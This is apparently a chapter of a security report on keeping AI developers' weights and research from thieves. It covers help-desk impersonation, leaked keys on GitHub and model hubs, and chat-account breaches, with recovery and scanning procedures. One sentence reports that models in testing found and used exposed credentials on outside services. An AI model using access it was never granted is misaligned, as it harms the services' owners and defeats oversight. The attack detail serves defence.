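In September 2023, attackers got into the casino company MGM Resorts through its IT help desk. MGM's chief executive later called the call center "the layer that got engineered", according to Trusona, which sells a product to prevent such attacks. MGM hasn't published what the agent checked, so it is unknown which step was missing. The popular story that the call took ten minutes comes from the criminals' side. The ransomware gang ALPHV said it had administrator control of MGM's Okta and Microsoft cloud systems and had encrypted more than 100 servers running virtual machines. *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack cost MGM an estimated $100 million. It also connects the attack to the charges against Buchanan, but the conspiracy he admitted ended in April 2023, five months earlier.

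Much more is public about the attack on Clorox, the cleaning products company, because Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Clorox alleges that on August 11, 2023, a caller posing as an employee asked for a new Okta password and then said they couldn't get into the company's remote-access system either, according to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*. The agent allegedly reset both passwords. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes one partial transcript in which the agent says, "So let me provide the password to you OK?"

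Over several calls that day, the desk also reset the employee's Microsoft second factor twice and changed the phone number that received codes by text. Clorox's rules required agents to use an identity-checking tool or, if it was unavailable, to ask for the manager's name and the account username. Clorox says the agent did neither and sent none of the required notices to the employee and the manager.

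The intruder used the account to look around the network and pick a second victim, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the intruder obtained resets for the second victim's account, which had privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but it still had to take its systems offline and process orders by hand. It spent $49 million on repairs and claims $380 million in total damages.

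These are allegations by Clorox, the plaintiff. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026).

The fallback check in Clorox's rules was weak in any case, because a caller may well have found the manager's name on a professional networking site. A notice to the manager would have been more useful, especially if it had arrived before the calls about the second account.

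The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) faced a better-prepared impostor. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), its chairman, Archie Norman, said that the attackers "appeared as an individual, with their details", and that the entry also involved a third party. He didn't say which check they had passed. They got in on April 17, 2025, and M&S noticed two days later. The company shut down many of its systems to contain them, which was harder because its old systems depended on each other. It said more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack.

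Norman estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) suggest he was about right. Adjusted profit fell by £210 million even though it included £100 million of insurance money, and M&S listed another £131 million of incident costs separately. Other things also affected profit that year, so the attack may not account for the whole fall.

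### A reset request from inside Slack

The 2021 theft from the games company Electronic Arts (EA) is closer to what an AI developer should fear, because the thieves wanted files and didn't need to stop the business. They told the news site Motherboard that they bought a stolen session cookie for $10 and used it to enter EA's Slack. They said they then messaged IT support on Slack to ask for a new multi-factor login token, and that this worked twice. EA confirmed the outline of their story.

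IT support seems to have accepted a message from an employee's Slack account as proof that the employee had sent it. The request got the thieves from one chat application into the corporate network. From there, they reached a system that developers used to build games and copied source code, including code for FIFA 21 and the Frostbite game engine. They claimed to have taken 780 gigabytes of data altogether, about the size of a model with 400 billion weights stored at two bytes each.

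### Callers who pose as the IT department

In the newest wave, attackers phone employees and pretend to be the help desk. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (January 2026) describes callers who direct employees to fake login pages with the employer's branding. The attackers capture the single sign-on login and enrol their own device as a second factor. ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns* reports that they then copy data and internal messages from cloud applications for extortion.

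Larsen, McLellan and colleagues at Google describe a similar campaign by a group that calls itself BlackFile. The group relays logins to Microsoft 365 and Okta and uses scripts to export files, so it can steal them much faster than a person could browse by hand.

The employee had no reliable way to verify the caller, and the login system let somebody with a relayed login add a new device. Security keys block the relay, and requiring an existing key for enrolment stops someone without one from adding a device. Employees also need a simple rule to hang up on anyone who claims to be from IT and call the desk on its published number.

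### Has this happened to an AI developer?

No intruder is publicly known to have broken into an AI developer by persuading a help desk to reset an account. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder who quietly copied files would not cause the kind of visible disruption to orders that made the attacks on Clorox and M&S hard to hide. AI developers also have the features that these groups exploit: single sign-on, many cloud applications, contractors, and employees who publish their job titles and talks online.

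### Cloned voices and faked video

An intruder evidently doesn't need a cloned voice to get an account reset. Nobody is reported to have used one at Clorox, where the agents allegedly asked no identity questions, and the FBI and CISA advisory doesn't mention voice cloning. But a company that fixes its help desk's basic checks should expect some callers to try harder.

The software company Retool reported such a call in 2023. One of its employees had entered credentials on a fake login page and then got a call from someone who sounded like a member of the IT team. Retool said the caller had faked a real colleague's voice. The employee gave the caller another login code, which let the attacker add a device to the employee's Okta account and eventually take over the accounts of 27 customers. Retool didn't publish a recording, so outsiders can't judge how good the imitation was or whether it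 persuaded the employee to share the code.

A video call doesn't prove a caller's identity either. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video meeting in which all the other participants, including a senior executive, were fake. This was payment fraud, but a help desk that relies on recognizing a caller's face could make the same mistake.

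Experiments suggest that people are poor at spotting cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The listeners heard short recordings and might have done better if they could have asked questions. But voice software has improved since then, and a help-desk agent usually hasn't heard the real employee speak.

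A familiar voice or face should count for little by itself. Calling the person back on a known number is a better check, because even a perfect impersonator would have to answer the call at that number.

### A recovery procedure

The evidence for the following steps comes mostly from attacks where they were missing, not from trials. An AI developer could use them whenever an employee has lost every normal way to sign in:

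1. The agent ends the call and rings the employee back on the number in her personnel record. A number that the caller supplies, or that changed recently, doesn't count. This step can fail if an attacker has persuaded the phone company to transfer the number, so the agent can't stop here.
2. The agent phones the employee's manager, again on a recorded number. The manager speaks to the employee separately before confirming the request. A chat message from the manager isn't enough, since an intruder may control that account too.
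3. Somebody checks the employee's face against her personnel photo and an identity document. A video call is acceptable for most staff. Anyone who can open or approve access to weights should appear in person.
4. The system notifies the employee's other devices and her manager before the reset takes effect. The notice includes a way to freeze the account at once.
5. A second agent approves resets for privileged accounts. The system then ends the account's existing sessions and removes the lost keys.
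6. Privileged access returns only after a waiting period, so that the real employee has time to see the notice and object.

Email is a poor channel for the notice in step 4. Red Sky Alliance reports that intruders in the 2026 campaigns used an add-on to delete security alerts and hide changes to the second factor. A prompt on the employee's old phone, or a call to it, is much harder for them to suppress.

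Outsourced staff should not be able to reset the accounts of people with access to model weights. Written rules weren't enough at Clorox, so the identity provider should refuse these resets when they come from a contractor's account. In-house agents can also be deceived, and nothing in MGM's case suggests otherwise. But a small in-house team can know the few dozen people who have this access, and the company can monitor every reset the team makes.

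| Employee | Who may reset the account | Identity check | When access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most staff | Any help-desk agent | Call back, manager, video | Immediately |
| Administrators and help-desk agents | Two in-house agents | Call back, manager, in person if possible | Ordinary access immediately; administrator rights after 24 hours |
| People who can open or approve access to weights | Two in-house agents | Call back, manager, in person | Ordinary access immediately; access to weights after 24 hours and a new approval |

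The 24-hour wait is an invented starting point. A shorter wait may be enough if the employee answers the notice on a device she enrolled long ago, but the wait may need to be longer over a weekend or during a long flight. The new approval means that an intruder who has fooled the help desk must also fool the people who grant access to the storage.

### What this costs a locked-out researcher

As an invented example, suppose 60 people at a developer can open or approve access to weights, and each loses every means of signing in once every three years. If each of the resulting 20 resets a year takes a full working day, the company loses 20 days of work a year. That is a small loss compared with those at Clorox or M&S, but some resets could take much longer. A researcher who loses her bag at a conference abroad might be unable to reach an office for a week, possibly while her training run is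 failing.

The company can prevent most of this trouble. A spare security key in an office safe lets a researcher regain access without calling anyone, and a traveller can keep her two keys in separate bags. At least two people should be able to look after each training run, so nobody has a reason to demand an emergency exception. If a researcher is still locked out abroad, she can have a loaned laptop and ordinary access after a video check, but no access to model weights until she returns.

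Agents also need permission to be unhelpful. Tom Roberts of New Zealand's NCSC says in the agency's *Attack on the helpdesk* that help desks "want to be helpful", and argues that their staff need support to stay wary. If managers judge agents by how quickly they close calls, careful agents will look slow. A senior executive who shouts at an agent for following the procedure does even more damage, because the agent may then give in to an impostor who does the same.

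### Testing the desk

Clorox says that its service desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week to discuss the rules. The calls were also recorded, and listening to a random sample each month might have shown, well before the attack, whether agents followed those rules.

The company should also authorize testers to call the desk, including any outsourced desk, at night as well as during the day. The testers should know the details that a prepared attacker would know. An agent passes only if the account is unchanged at the end of the test, so one who sounds suspicious of the caller but resets the password fails.

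A few test calls prove little. Suppose, for illustration, that agents skip the checks in one call out of ten and that each call is independent. Five test calls would miss the problem about 59% of the time (0.9^5), while thirty would miss it about 4% of the time. An attacker can also keep calling until one agent makes a mistake, so agents should record every failed check where their colleagues can see it. A second failure should lock recovery for that account until the security team has spoken to the employee.

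Other tests don't need an actor. An administrator can use a contractor's login to try to reset a test account in the protected group, which the system should refuse. The security team can also compare the identity provider's list of resets with the help desk's records. Every reset should have a matching call back, a manager's confirmation and a notice that reached the employee. If any of these is missing, someone should phone the employee.

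## Finding and revoking keys left in code repositories and model hubs

An intruder who finds a working key in public code doesn't have to infect a laptop or trick a help-desk agent. Programs use most of these keys, so the keys usually work without a second factor, and many never expire. If a key opens the storage that holds a model's weights, the intruder can download them without breaking into any other system.

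### How keys get into files

An engineer writing a script to read training data from cloud storage may paste the storage key into the code because that is the quickest way to supply it. She means to remove the key later, but commits the script to the repository first. In the survey *Pushed by Accident*, 30.3% of 109 developers had come across a leaked secret.

Machine-learning researchers often work in notebooks, documents that store code together with its output. If a researcher prints settings that include a key while looking for a bug, the notebook saves the key in the output, where it stays even if she removes it from the code. Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, can pick up a settings file containing keys during the build. Programs also write keys into their logs, typically while reporting an error. Keys leak in the same ways on model hubs, where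 people publish and download models. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, keeps each model in a repository much like a code repository.

AI agents have added more places where keys can be exposed. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, and their configuration files often contain the keys for those tools. Users following some official setup guides put the keys there. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes two other kinds of leak that existing scanners don't cover: keys written into an agent's plain-English instructions, and keys printed as output that the model then reads.

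Deleting a key from a repository leaves it in the history. Git, the program behind most code repositories, keeps the old version of a file whenever somebody commits (saves) a change, so anyone who can read the repository can still retrieve the key. The owner can rewrite the history, but that doesn't change the copies other people have already made. Container images have a similar problem because they consist of layers, and a file deleted in a later layer is still present in the earlier one.

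### How scanners find them

A secret scanner usually starts by looking for known key formats. Amazon's access key IDs begin with "AKIA", for example, and Hugging Face's user tokens begin with "hf_". Searching for the prefix and the right number of characters finds these keys with few mistakes.

Other keys have no fixed format, so the scanner looks for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

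H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the share of the string's characters that are x. Eight identical letters score 0 bits per character, and eight different characters score 3. But "password" scores 2.75, because only one of its letters repeats. Entropy is therefore a poor test for short strings, and good scanners also reject strings that contain ordinary words or obvious sequences.

A scanner can check whether a key still works by sending the service a harmless request. For example, Hugging Face's "whoami" request returns the token's owner, the owner's organizations and the token's permissions.

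An attacker may still be able to use a key that a scanner couldn't confirm as valid. A private key doesn't identify the server it opens, so the scanner may have nowhere to test it, and some keys work only from inside the company's network. GitGuardian estimates that companies would miss 46% of critical secrets if they dealt only with those a scanner had confirmed as valid. GitGuardian sells secret scanning and uses its own definition of "critical", so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution.

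### What the studies have counted

*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large study of keys leaked on GitHub. The researchers searched new public files for almost six months in 2017 and 2018, and also scanned a snapshot of 13% of GitHub's public repositories. They looked for 15 types of API key and four types of private key, then filtered out strings that didn't look random. This left 201,642 different secrets, and the leaks affected more than 100,000 repositories. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try using any of the keys. They reviewed a sample of 240 secrets by hand and estimated that 89% of the total were sensitive.

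About 6% of the secrets were gone an hour after the researchers found them, but 81% were still there after 16 days. None of the people who removed a secret but kept the repository had rewritten its history, so those secrets remained available there. New files appeared in GitHub's search results after a median of 20 seconds, so developers have almost no time to remove a secret before others can find it.

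GitGuardian's yearly scan of public GitHub found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025. Keys for AI services made up 1.28 million of these, 81% more than in 2024. The company reports a 34% rise in the total, but *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes its earlier 2024 count of 23.77 million, which would make the rise about 21%. GitGuardian's newer chart shows 21 million for 2024, so the company seems to have revised its count. It also added 105 detectors in 2025. Even if the 34% is right, public commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly, and there is little sign that people have become more careless with keys.

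Across 2025, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. By December, the rate for Claude Code commits had fallen to about the same as for people working without it.

GitGuardian's most worrying finding is that exposed keys keep working for years. In January 2026 it retested secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still did. A year earlier the figure had been nearly 70%, so owners had cancelled only about one in twelve of the surviving keys in that year. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that during testing its models had found and used publicly exposed credentials on outside services, including four accounts on four services.

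An AI developer's private repositories are a risk too. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An intruder who can read internal code, as the TanStack attackers could at OpenAI, may find many keys. GitGuardian also found that 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. Only 4% of incidents involved both code and these tools, so a company that scans only its code will miss most of the keys in these tools.

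### Leaks on model hubs

Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public AI applications on the model-hosting platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They found 3,418 different hard-coded tokens in 4,846 of the applications (about 0.5%). Most of the tokens were in source code, even though Hugging Face runs a secret scanner.

Container images contained hundreds more keys. The image for one official Replicate application included a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's account. The same token was in the images of 76 other applications.

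Leaks through logs were harder to assess. Many developers had followed Hugging Face's instructions and put their keys in its secret store, but their programs then printed the keys into public logs. The study's software flagged 936 applications for possible leaks of this kind. The researchers checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94, which suggests that about 176 of the 936 leaked keys.

The software may have missed many more leaks. The researchers also checked 100 high-risk applications that it had passed, and found two that leaked keys through their logs. They considered this a low miss rate, but 2% of the more than 30,000 applications that used secrets and wrote logs would be over 600 missed leaks, several times the number caught. The true rate is probably lower, since the 100 came from an especially risky group.

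For its *Exposure Report*, the security company Wiz in 2025 scanned the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list of private AI businesses, leaving out a few with no presence on GitHub, and found working secrets from 65% of them. Wiz searched much more widely than an ordinary scanner does, covering old versions, deleted copies of repositories, build logs and employees' personal repositories. One company had a leak even though it had no public repositories.

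The 65% figure is a poor measure of how many companies exposed something important. A company counted if it had exposed one working key, and the Forbes list includes many businesses that build products on other companies' models. Wiz also sells security software. The individual cases it reports are more informative because a few of the keys gave access to models.

### Keys that query, download or alter

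A leaked AI key may lead to anything from an unpaid bill to a stolen model, depending on what the key permits.

| The key permits | Typical example | What a thief can do | Does it take weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a model | API key from an AI provider | Get answers at the owner's expense | No |
| Downloading files | Hugging Face read token, cloud storage key | Copy every file within the key's scope | Yes, if those files include weights |
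| Altering files | Upload-only storage key | Replace or damage a model, or add harmful code | No, unless the key also allows reading |

In the best-known leak from a large AI developer, an xAI employee published an API key on GitHub that could query unreleased models. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the leak in 2025. GitGuardian had warned the employee about two months earlier, but the key still worked. Anyone who found it could have studied the models, but not downloaded their weights.

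Keys that allow downloads have also leaked. Wiz found a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository belonging to an AI company, which didn't allow Wiz to name it. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models. The company's employees had also leaked keys for Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training runs, and these keys exposed the training data of many private models.

An earlier investigation found the same problem on a larger scale. In November 2023, Lanyado, of the security company Lasso, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face API tokens and tested each one (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023). Of these, 1,681 worked, and they reached the accounts of 723 organizations. Lanyado says the tokens gave access to more than 10,000 private models.

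At least 655 of the tokens gave write access. Lanyado used one to create an empty repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account. The danger was that an attacker could replace a model that people had downloaded millions of times. Stealing the Llama 2 weights would have been pointless, since Meta was already giving them away. The tokens Lasso found also gave similar control over the accounts behind two other popular models, Pythia and Bloom.

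Lanyado also downloaded a private Microsoft model with a type of token that Hugging Face had officially retired. These tokens no longer gave write access, but they still gave read access. Hugging Face removed the remaining access after Lasso reported it, and Meta, Google and Microsoft revoked their exposed tokens the day they learned of them.

These two investigations are among the clearest public evidence that a single leaked credential can expose weights. Neither shows that a criminal took any weights or that the private models were valuable. Many may have been small experiments. A developer of very large models is more likely to keep its main checkpoints in its own cloud storage, but a storage key can leak in the same way, as happened at Microsoft.

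### Microsoft's storage link

In July 2020 a Microsoft AI research team posted a link on GitHub for downloading its image-recognition models. The link contained a shared access signature, which grants access to files in Microsoft's cloud without a login. According to SC Media, such a link can cover a single file or a whole storage account, and can grant anything from read access to full control.

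iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed* reports that this link covered the entire account. Anyone who had it could reach 38 terabytes of private data the team never meant to share. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* says this included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Sensitive Data via Misconfigured Azure Storage* (2023) adds that somebody could have inserted malicious code into the models, so the link evidently allowed changes as well as downloads.

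Wiz reported the exposure to Microsoft on June 22, 2023, almost three years after it began. Microsoft told The Record that the mistake had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

No private weights are known to have leaked, but 38 terabytes could hold almost 50 copies of a 400-billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight. If the account had held checkpoints, anyone with the link could have downloaded them. The team published the link on purpose, so a secret scanner might have missed the problem, and someone had to open the link to see how much it covered.

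### Keys that another company stores

Keeping keys in a secret store is much safer than leaving them in code, but the store can be breached too. Around June 1, 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to the secrets of Spaces, its service for hosting applications, and told affected users to replace them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* points out that the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder copied or misused every secret, but users had to treat their secrets as compromised even if they had followed recommended practice.

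On the night of October 16, 2026, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode, which makes a popular coding agent, was about to shut down. OpenCode's optional Console service lets a team save its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in one place, so that members can use the models without seeing the key. The company told 1.4% of Console users that their keys "may have been exposed", according to Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*.

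OpenCode hasn't confirmed that the intruder copied or used any keys. Several users say somebody did, and The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) lists claimed losses of $168 to $1,700. OpenCode said the breach was "related to a large-scale distillation attack" but didn't explain the connection. Distillers need huge numbers of answers from a model, so stolen API keys would be useful to them.

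These were keys for querying, so the breach didn't put the providers' weights at risk. But some users didn't realize that deleting a key from Console only removes OpenCode's copy, and that the provider will keep accepting the key from anyone else who has it. A spending limit in Console doesn't help either, because a thief can send requests straight to the provider.

### Clearing out old keys and preventing new ones

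An AI developer that has never searched for its own keys should expect to find some. It can work through the problem in this order, but must deal with any live key as soon as it appears:

1. Scan the full history. The search should cover every version of every repository, and also notebooks, container images, logs, chat and the company's accounts on model hubs. It should include public code in employees' personal accounts, where Wiz found keys that ordinary scans miss.
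2. Block new keys before they enter a repository. A scanner on the engineer's laptop can check each commit, and the code host should check again when she uploads it, because she can switch off the first scanner.
3. Replace long-lived keys with short-lived tokens that programs request as they run.
4. Narrow what each remaining key can do. A program that only uploads checkpoints doesn't need to read old ones, and a program that reads one dataset doesn't need the whole storage account.
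5. When a key leaks, revoke it first and clean up the files afterwards.

Blocking works best for keys with a known format. GitGuardian found 113,000 DeepSeek keys in 2025, and thinks that keys from new AI companies get past GitHub's own blocking more easily. An AI developer should therefore give scanner makers the format of its own keys, as Wiz recommends. For strings that only look random, a warning is better than a block, because engineers would soon learn to override all alerts if four in five were wrong, as in the study of Hugging Face logs.

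Short-lived tokens are the most effective fix for old leaks, because a one-hour token that leaked in 2022 expired within the hour and nobody has to find and revoke it. To switch to them, engineers have to change every program that relies on a permanent key, and they should start with the programs that can access checkpoint storage.

The order in step 5 matters because cleaning up is slow and often incomplete. In data that malware had collected from 6,943 machines, GitGuardian found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. Revoking a key disables every copy at once, including any already stolen. GitGuardian also found container registries that their owners had made private without revoking the keys inside, and some of those keys still worked.

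Poireault summarizes advice on OpenCode from the security company Safeguard, which recommends creating a replacement key before revoking the old one so that programs can switch over. That is reasonable if a thief could use the key only to run up a bill. If a leaked key can be used to download weights, the AI company should revoke it immediately, even if that stops a training run. In both cases, someone should then test the old key to confirm that the service rejects it.

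Outsiders sometimes find a leaked key before the company does, and they need a way to report it. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to report leaks to AI companies either didn't reach the company or got no reply. A published address for security reports costs very little, but it is useful only if the people who read the reports can revoke a key themselves at any hour.

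## Limiting what a stolen account can read in chat: the 2023 OpenAI breach

Keys sometimes leak through company chat, but an intruder may find the conversations more useful than the keys. In early 2023, somebody got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it, and The Star republished the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The two people said the intruder didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

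OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to Dey and Timsina of Reuters, but not the public or the FBI. They kept the news private because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they saw no threat to national security. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The second reason is fairly weak, since a private individual could still sell a stolen training method to someone able to use it.

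Neither OpenAI nor the Times has said how the intruder got in. OpenAI told Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the "underlying security issue", which could mean a flaw in the forum's software, a setting that left the forum open, or a login without a second factor. The breach is therefore not a proven case of credential theft. But if the forum was open to most employees, a thief with any one of their accounts could have read the same discussions.

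### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Some employees worried that China or another foreign state could also steal the company's technology. One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems. After the breach, he sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports Aschenbrenner's account. He says he wrote the memo a few weeks before a major security incident and shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly found it helpful. In it, he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. He says that when he sent it to the board after the incident, the leadership was very unhappy and HR gave him a formal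 warning. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he also says HR called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, according to Goldman's profile of him in Fortune (2025). He had shared a document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers. He says that this was normal at OpenAI at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, although the company had already published a similar timeline. He says OpenAI told him outright that the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned again.

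OpenAI's spokesperson said that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The two accounts of the dismissal conflict, and neither provides much information about how good the security was.

Better evidence on that came in November 2026 from a Reuters story, which AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a determined thief could find crucial information. The sources are anonymous, but their accounts support Aschenbrenner's general complaint.

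OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organizations in the world. OpenAI and one of the five sources said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that its main repository doesn't contain model weights.

### What chat is worth to a thief

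Model weights are too large to paste into a message, but a training method may fit in a few sentences. RAND calls techniques that make AI systems cheaper to train or run, or better at their work, "algorithmic insights". Across language models released from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are 16 months out of date needs about four times as much computing power to get the same result. A few stolen chat threads wouldn't close the whole gap, but they could save a rival some expensive experiments.

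A thief who copies a model's weights can run that model immediately. Using a stolen training method takes computers, data and skilled engineers, but the method may improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had stolen this technique before it was published could have made any language model it trained much more useful.

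Chat can also help an intruder reach the weights. Besides the keys that engineers paste into it, chat may contain messages about a failed training run that name the storage system holding the checkpoints and the service account that writes to it. An intruder who already has some access then doesn't have to search the network for either.

An intruder can learn about people from chat as easily as about machines. A few weeks of messages can reveal who approves access to the weights, who is on holiday, and how a particular researcher words a request. These details would help the intruder sound convincing in a call to the help desk, or in a message from the stolen account like the ones the Electronic Arts thieves said they sent to IT support.

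### Which attackers could get it

RAND's report extends the earlier one on weights. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, and defines five "insight security levels", one for each class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. Twenty experts judged which attacks each class could carry out. They thought that even amateurs (OC1) could exploit exposed credentials, trick employees or find a badly configured system. These are a small group's judgments about what is feasible, so they are weak evidence of how often such thefts happen. They are consistent with the belief of OpenAI's executives that the 2023 intruder, who obtained research discussions, was a private individual.

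The report's central recommendation is compartmentalization, which applies least privilege to knowledge by letting each person see only the information her work requires. RAND expects the first two levels to impose little burden, and the third to add formal data classification and an insider threat programme. The fourth and fifth would probably change how the whole organization works, with measures such as isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel. RAND leaves the developer to decide which insights deserve which level.

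The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal something at a conference or a party. No setting in a chat application prevents that. But a stolen chat account may expose several years of ideas, rather than the one idea that a conversation at a party usually reveals.

### Disney's Slack channels

The 2024 theft from Disney shows how much one account can expose, and we know how the attacker got in. Ryan Kramer, a 25-year-old Californian, posted a program online that he said would make AI-generated art but that contained malware, according to *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California. A Disney employee downloaded it to a personal computer in April or May, which gave Kramer access to an online account that stored the employee's personal and work passwords.

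One of those logins opened the employee's Slack account. In May, Kramer used it to download about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of Disney's channels (more than 10,000, according to TechRadar's *Hacker pleads guilty to illegally accessing Disney Slack channels*). SecurityWeek reports that the data included source code, details of unreleased projects and more login credentials.

In July, Kramer posed as a Russian activist group called NullBulge and threatened to publish everything. When the employee didn't respond, Kramer released the files, along with the employee's medical and bank records. Disney began investigating that month, after NullBulge announced the theft and about two months after the download.

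The stolen Disney account could read 10,000 Slack channels, more than anyone needs to do a job. Keeping work passwords off home computers might have prevented the theft, but giving the account access to fewer channels would have made the theft much smaller however Kramer got in. Disney later moved from Slack to Microsoft Teams, which helps little if each employee can still read as much there.

### Closing channels by default

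In many companies, any employee can read the full history of most chat channels and search them all at once. Companies can instead make each new channel private unless somebody has a reason to open it to all employees.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees and each account has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year. (Both numbers are invented.) If all 2,000 can read a channel about training methods, the chance that a thief gets an account that can read it is

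1 − 0.995^2000 > 99.9%.

If only the 30 people on the project can read it, the chance is

1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 14%.

The calculation assumes that thefts are independent and that the thief takes accounts at random. An attacker who knows the names of the 30 people will target them, so the real figure for the closed channel is probably higher. But those 30 people can have the strictest device controls and the shortest login sessions, which would be hard to impose on everybody.

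Closed channels slow research down. A researcher whose training run keeps failing may never learn that another team has already solved the same problem. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by AsiaOne, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. If joining a channel takes days, people will also set up groups in their personal messaging apps, where the company can't see messages or revoke access.

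A sensible compromise is to restrict channels about unreleased training methods, model designs and security systems to invited members, and leave most of the others open. Each restricted channel needs an owner who can admit a colleague within the hour. Its membership also needs regular review, because people who change projects rarely remove themselves, and an intruder could read a channel with 800 members by stealing any one of their accounts.

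### Deleting old messages

If a company has kept five years of messages, written at a steady rate, deleting everything older than 90 days leaves about 5% of them for a thief to read. That removes a lot of forgotten passwords and abandoned plans, but much less of what a rival wants, since the newest research is usually the most valuable.

Researchers also lose more from deletion than other staff do. Old threads record which experiments failed and why, and a team that can't find them may use a week of computing time repeating a failed experiment. The company can move useful results into documents with their own access lists and let the rest of the chat expire, but this takes staff time. Lawsuits may also require it to keep some messages. Short retention therefore suits research discussions less well than casual chat and urgent repair work, where people paste the most keys.

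### Scanning for secrets

Checking messages for keys adds almost no work for researchers. A scanner can warn an engineer before she sends a message containing a storage key, or hide the message seconds after she sends it. If the message has already been sent, the scanner should also alert somebody who can revoke the key.

Scanning chat messages for keys protects the systems that the keys open. It does almost nothing to protect the research discussed in those messages, because a scanner can recognize a key by its format but can't reliably recognize a new idea about training. Scanning is still the first change I would make to a chat system, because nobody has to work differently.

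### Limiting export and search

A daily download limit would have slowed Kramer. At a hypothetical limit of 5 gigabytes a day, downloading 1.1 terabytes would take 220 days. But a 2,000-word discussion of a training method takes up only about 12 kilobytes as plain text, so a thief could download more than 400,000 of them a day without exceeding that limit. The company should also limit how many channels an account can open in an hour and how many it can search at once.

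New employees will hit those limits because they legitimately read a lot in their first weeks. Instead of locking them out, the system could prompt them to log in again with a security key, which someone using a copied session token can't do.

The limits also have to cover connected applications. A thief who takes over an employee's AI assistant, as the Hacktron researchers did at OpenAI, could use it to search any chat it is connected to without opening Slack.

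Companies' own AI tools make this kind of search much easier. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that, according to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The charges are allegations, and Alfozan had his own login, but someone who had stolen his account could presumably have asked the tool the same questions.

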